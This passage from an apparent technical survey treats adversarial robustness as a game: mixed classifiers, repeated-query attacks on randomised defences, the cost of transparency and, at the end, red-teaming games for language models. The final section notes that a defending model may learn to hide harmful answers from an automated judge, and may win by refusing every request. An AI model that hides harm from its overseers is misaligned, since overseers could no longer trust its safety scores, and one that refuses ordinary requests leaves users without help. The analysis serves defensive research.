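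Their remedy, ReBAT, lowers the learning rate less sharply and keeps the network's predictions close to those of a running average of its past weights. The attacker still maximises cross-entropy. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Network | Training | Best | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | PGD | 47.51% | 42.31% |
| | ReBAT | 51.13% | 51.22% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | PGD | 51.94% | 45.87% |
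| | ReBAT | 54.78% | 54.80% |

This is the best empirical reply to Robey and colleagues, who attribute robust overfitting to using the wrong surrogate for the attacker's objective. Changing that objective removes the overfitting, but so does restraining the classifier while leaving the objective alone. The surrogate therefore can't be the only cause, and it may not be the main one.

A double-oracle method that trains a network to convergence on stored perturbations gives the classifier a further advantage, because those perturbations stay fixed while the network trains. This is another reason to estimate the payoffs on images that no network has trained on.

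Theory partly supports using payoffs estimated that way. *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* (2019) studies games whose payoffs are known only from samples. A tiny change in the payoffs can add or remove exact equilibria, but approximate equilibria are more stable. In the earlier bound, for example, payoff errors of up to $\eta$ added only $2\eta$ to the exploitability. *Regret Pruning for Learning Equilibria in Simulation-Based Games* (2022) builds on the same result, for a simulator whose samples are noisy but unbiased. Error rates on training images, however, are biased because the networks were fitted to those images.

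With five networks, ten attack procedures and 10,000 unseen images, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, puts all 50 estimated error rates within two percentage points of their true values with 95% confidence. An equilibrium of the estimated table then has an exploitability of at most four points in the true table. This bound is pessimistic, but it is as large as most of the gains from mixing. It also covers only the ten attack procedures in the table.

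### A draw that is fresh and hidden

A mixed strategy protects the classifier because the attacker must commit to an altered image before the defender randomly draws which classifier to use. The theorem applies to a single round, but a real attacker can send the same image again and get a new draw.

If the mixture answers correctly with probability $p$ and makes a fresh draw each time, it is right $N$ times in a row with probability $p^N$. For $p=1/2$, this is 25% after two tries and less than 1% after seven. A deterministic classifier gives the same answer every time, so an attacker gains nothing by repeating a failed attack.

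For the even mixture of $f_1$ and $f_2$, half of the inputs always fail and the other half fail with probability 1/2 on each try. The chance of at least one error in $N$ tries is therefore $1-(1/2)^{N+1}$. This is 3/4 for one try and just over 98% for five, and it approaches 1, the risk of each classifier alone, as $N$ grows.

The attacker may also change the perturbation between tries, and then eventually succeeds on any input where at least one member is vulnerable. In the earlier case, $f_1$ is vulnerable on one half of the data and $f_2$ on the other. Every mixture has a risk of 0.5 against a single try, but against a persistent attacker the risk goes to 1, twice that of either classifier on its own. The diversity that makes mixing attractive against a single try therefore increases the risk against repeated tries. On a smaller scale, mixing the four ResNet-18 networks that Dbouk and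 Shanbhag trained independently gained 2.8 percentage points against a single try, and enough tries would eliminate that gain.

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this the Nag Factor, after children who repeat a request until a parent gives in. They tested randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. For each CIFAR-10 test image they computed 100,000 noisy predictions, and compared fresh noise on every try with one fixed set of noise patterns. The version with fresh noise lost accuracy as the number of tries grew and fell below the fixed version, even with the usual 100 copies per vote. (They state the inequality for every image, but it holds only on average, because a fixed draw can be wrong on an image that fresh draws usually get right.)

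Lucas and colleagues also asked whether randomness had contributed to robustness. Under PGD, random and fixed smoothing were about equally accurate once each vote used five or more copies. Another defence, DiffPure, adds noise to an image and then removes it with a generative model. Its accuracy was 88% with fresh noise, 67% with one fixed noise pattern and 83% with two alternating patterns. Three patterns matched fresh noise. The researchers concluded that most of the robustness came from deterministic parts of the defences, and recommended avoiding randomness where possible.

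That second finding doesn't hold for mixtures of networks. Fixing the random draw leaves a single network, which for $f_1$ and $f_2$ removes the whole benefit of mixing. The deterministic alternative, running every network and averaging the outputs, was about as robust as a random draw in the comparison with BARRE. It may be worth the extra computation where attackers can easily try again.

Less demanding precautions help only partly. The classifier could derive its random choice of network from the image itself, so that identical submissions get identical answers, but an attacker could then get a new draw by changing one pixel by a single step. Drawing once and keeping that network prevents new draws, but the attacker may gradually learn from its answers which network it is. Limiting the number of tries helps in either case.

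### What the attacker knows

*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* measures how much security is lost by revealing the outcome of the draw. In its game, introduced earlier, each side chooses between defended and undefended models, and the attacker works on a substitute for the real target. The payoffs come from nine attacks and 181 models. Under one of the attacks, VNI-FGSM, the target models had these average error rates:

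| Dataset | Attacker's substitute | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | undefended | 85.55% | 15.68% |
| | defended | 29.82% | 29.47% |
| ImageNet | undefended | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| | defended | 34.84% | 36.41% |

The pure equilibrium on CIFAR-10 has a value of 29.47%. The defended target is better by only 0.35 points against a defended substitute, so a somewhat different selection of models could have produced a mixed equilibrium.

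On ImageNet each side wants to react to the other. The attacker does best by matching the defender's choice, and the defender by avoiding the match. If the defender uses an undefended model with probability $q$, the two attacks do equally well when

$$58.16\,q+30.01\,(1-q)=34.84\,q+36.41\,(1-q),$$

which gives $q\approx0.215$, the probability mentioned earlier, and a value of 36.07%. A defender who has to reveal the choice picks the defended model, and the attacker then achieves 36.41%. The cost of transparency is the difference, 0.34 points. On CIFAR-10 it is zero, since there was no randomness to reveal.

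Revealing the defender's choice lowered the defender's score in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and dataset, by 0.05 to 1.04 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.02 to 0.64 points on ImageNet. When the attacker could also choose among the nine attacks, revealing the defender's choice made no difference on CIFAR-10 and lowered the score by 0.18 points on ImageNet. By the minimax theorem, publishing only the probabilities would not have lowered the score.

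Keeping the draw secret therefore helped very little in these games. It might help more with a list of networks designed to fail in different ways. Even the small benefit seen here is overstated, because the game assumes that the network weights stay secret. An attacker who can inspect an undefended model can fool it on nearly every image, so each percentage point of probability on that model then adds almost a percentage point of error.

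Published benchmarks of such transferred attacks had prepared perturbations only on undefended models, and the option they left out had a much larger effect. On CIFAR-10, the best attack prepared on an undefended model raised the error of defended targets by 4.61 points, whereas the best attack prepared on a defended model raised it by 17.19. A defender who solved the game using only attacks prepared on undefended models would have badly underestimated the game's value.

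### Perturbations outside the budget

With exact oracles, an equilibrium's guarantee holds against every attack method that respects the budget, including methods nobody has invented yet. Training against one particular method gives no such guarantee. A network that Robey and colleagues trained with FGSM classified 94.22% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly under FGSM, compared with 75.43% of clean images. Its accuracy fell to 1.49% under ten steps of PGD at the same budget, and to 0% under AutoPGD.

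Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*, make the same complaint about adversarial training in general and offer an algorithm with a proof instead. The algorithm controls the probability that an input lies within Euclidean distance $r$ of the classifier's boundary. It fits a polynomial and certified limits on how much it can vary within that distance, then picks a random threshold once to get a deterministic classifier. Suppose that, for every $r$, each classifier in a class of robust classifiers has at most a share $Kr$ of the data within distance $r$ of its boundary. The algorithm's adversarial risk then exceeds the lowest ordinary error in that class by at most a constant times $Kr$.

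The guarantee holds for two classes and normally distributed inputs. The running time is about $d^{1/r^2}$ in $d$ dimensions, ignoring constants and logarithms in the exponent. With the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image and $r=0.1$, that is roughly $10^{349}$ steps. Lange and colleagues present the result as a step towards a theory of efficient robust learning, and the method is far from usable on images.

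Even this proof covers only the stated norm and distance. A change can be small in one norm and large in another. An $\ell_2$ budget of 128/255 lets the attacker change a single colour value by 128 steps, 16 times the usual $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8. Changing all 3,072 values by 8 steps each stays within that $\ell_\infty$ limit but gives a Euclidean length of 1.74, more than three times the $\ell_2$ budget. A guarantee for one budget therefore leaves uncovered most of the changes the other allows. Shifting a photograph by one pixel, which a person would hardly notice, usually exceeds both limits.

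Training against one kind of attack may still give some protection against others. Pinot and colleagues trained their single CIFAR-10 network only against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, but it also had some resistance to $\ell_2$ attacks. This resistance didn't follow from any theorem on the game and could only be found by testing.

Changes such as weather, a different camera or another hospital's equipment don't fit within a small norm bound. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) treats changes in the data separately from small perturbations, partly by training on learned models of natural variation. In the game, these variations are new moves for the attacker. A defender can add any change that someone has thought of and can model, but the equilibrium of the enlarged game still gives no guarantee against other changes.

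### Games between language models

*Red Teaming Game* (Ma et al., 2023) applies the same approach to language models. Several models write prompts meant to draw out harmful answers, and another model tries to answer safely. The method builds up strategies for both sides and searches for an approximate Nash equilibrium. Later work, such as *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, changes the training method but keeps the contest between attacker and defender.

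The main obstacle to a guarantee for prompts is defining the payoff and the set of permitted moves. The number of possible prompts matters less, because a length limit makes it finite, and the minimax theorem then still applies to a well-defined payoff. For images, the budget limits the attacker and ensures that the altered picture still deserves its original label, so anyone can count the errors. A prompt has no original that could limit the attacker's changes or supply the correct label.

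A person or a model therefore has to judge each answer, and at the scale of training it is usually a model. Robey's thesis compares six automatic judges of harmful answers with the majority vote of three human experts, measuring how often each judge raises a false alarm or misses a harmful answer. Any such error becomes an error in the payoff table. An attacking model that trains against a flawed judge may learn to produce answers that the judge wrongly labels harmful, and a defending model may learn to hide harm from the judge. The equilibrium of the judged game can then be far from the equilibrium of the intended game.

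The defending model can also easily win a game that counts only harmful answers by refusing everything. This resembles $f_3$, which was perfect against the attacks on its list and wrong about every unaltered input. The remedy is also similar, in that the game has to include ordinary requests and penalise unhelpful answers to them. If the attacker gains nothing when the model refuses ordinary requests, the game is no longer zero-sum, and the two orders of play may no longer give the same value.

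Language models usually generate text partly at random, so repeated tries matter more for them than for image classifiers. If a model has a 1% chance of giving a harmful answer to a prompt, it has a 63% chance of giving at least one in 100 independent tries.

JailbreakBench, a public test described in the same thesis, sets the attacker's targets by listing 100 harmful behaviours in ten categories. This makes results comparable, as RobustBench does for images. But RobustBench also limits how much the attacker may change an image, whereas JailbreakBench leaves the wording of prompts open. A low attack success rate on JailbreakBench is therefore evidence only about the prompts that someone has tried, and a proof could not cover the rest because no budget limits what they can be.
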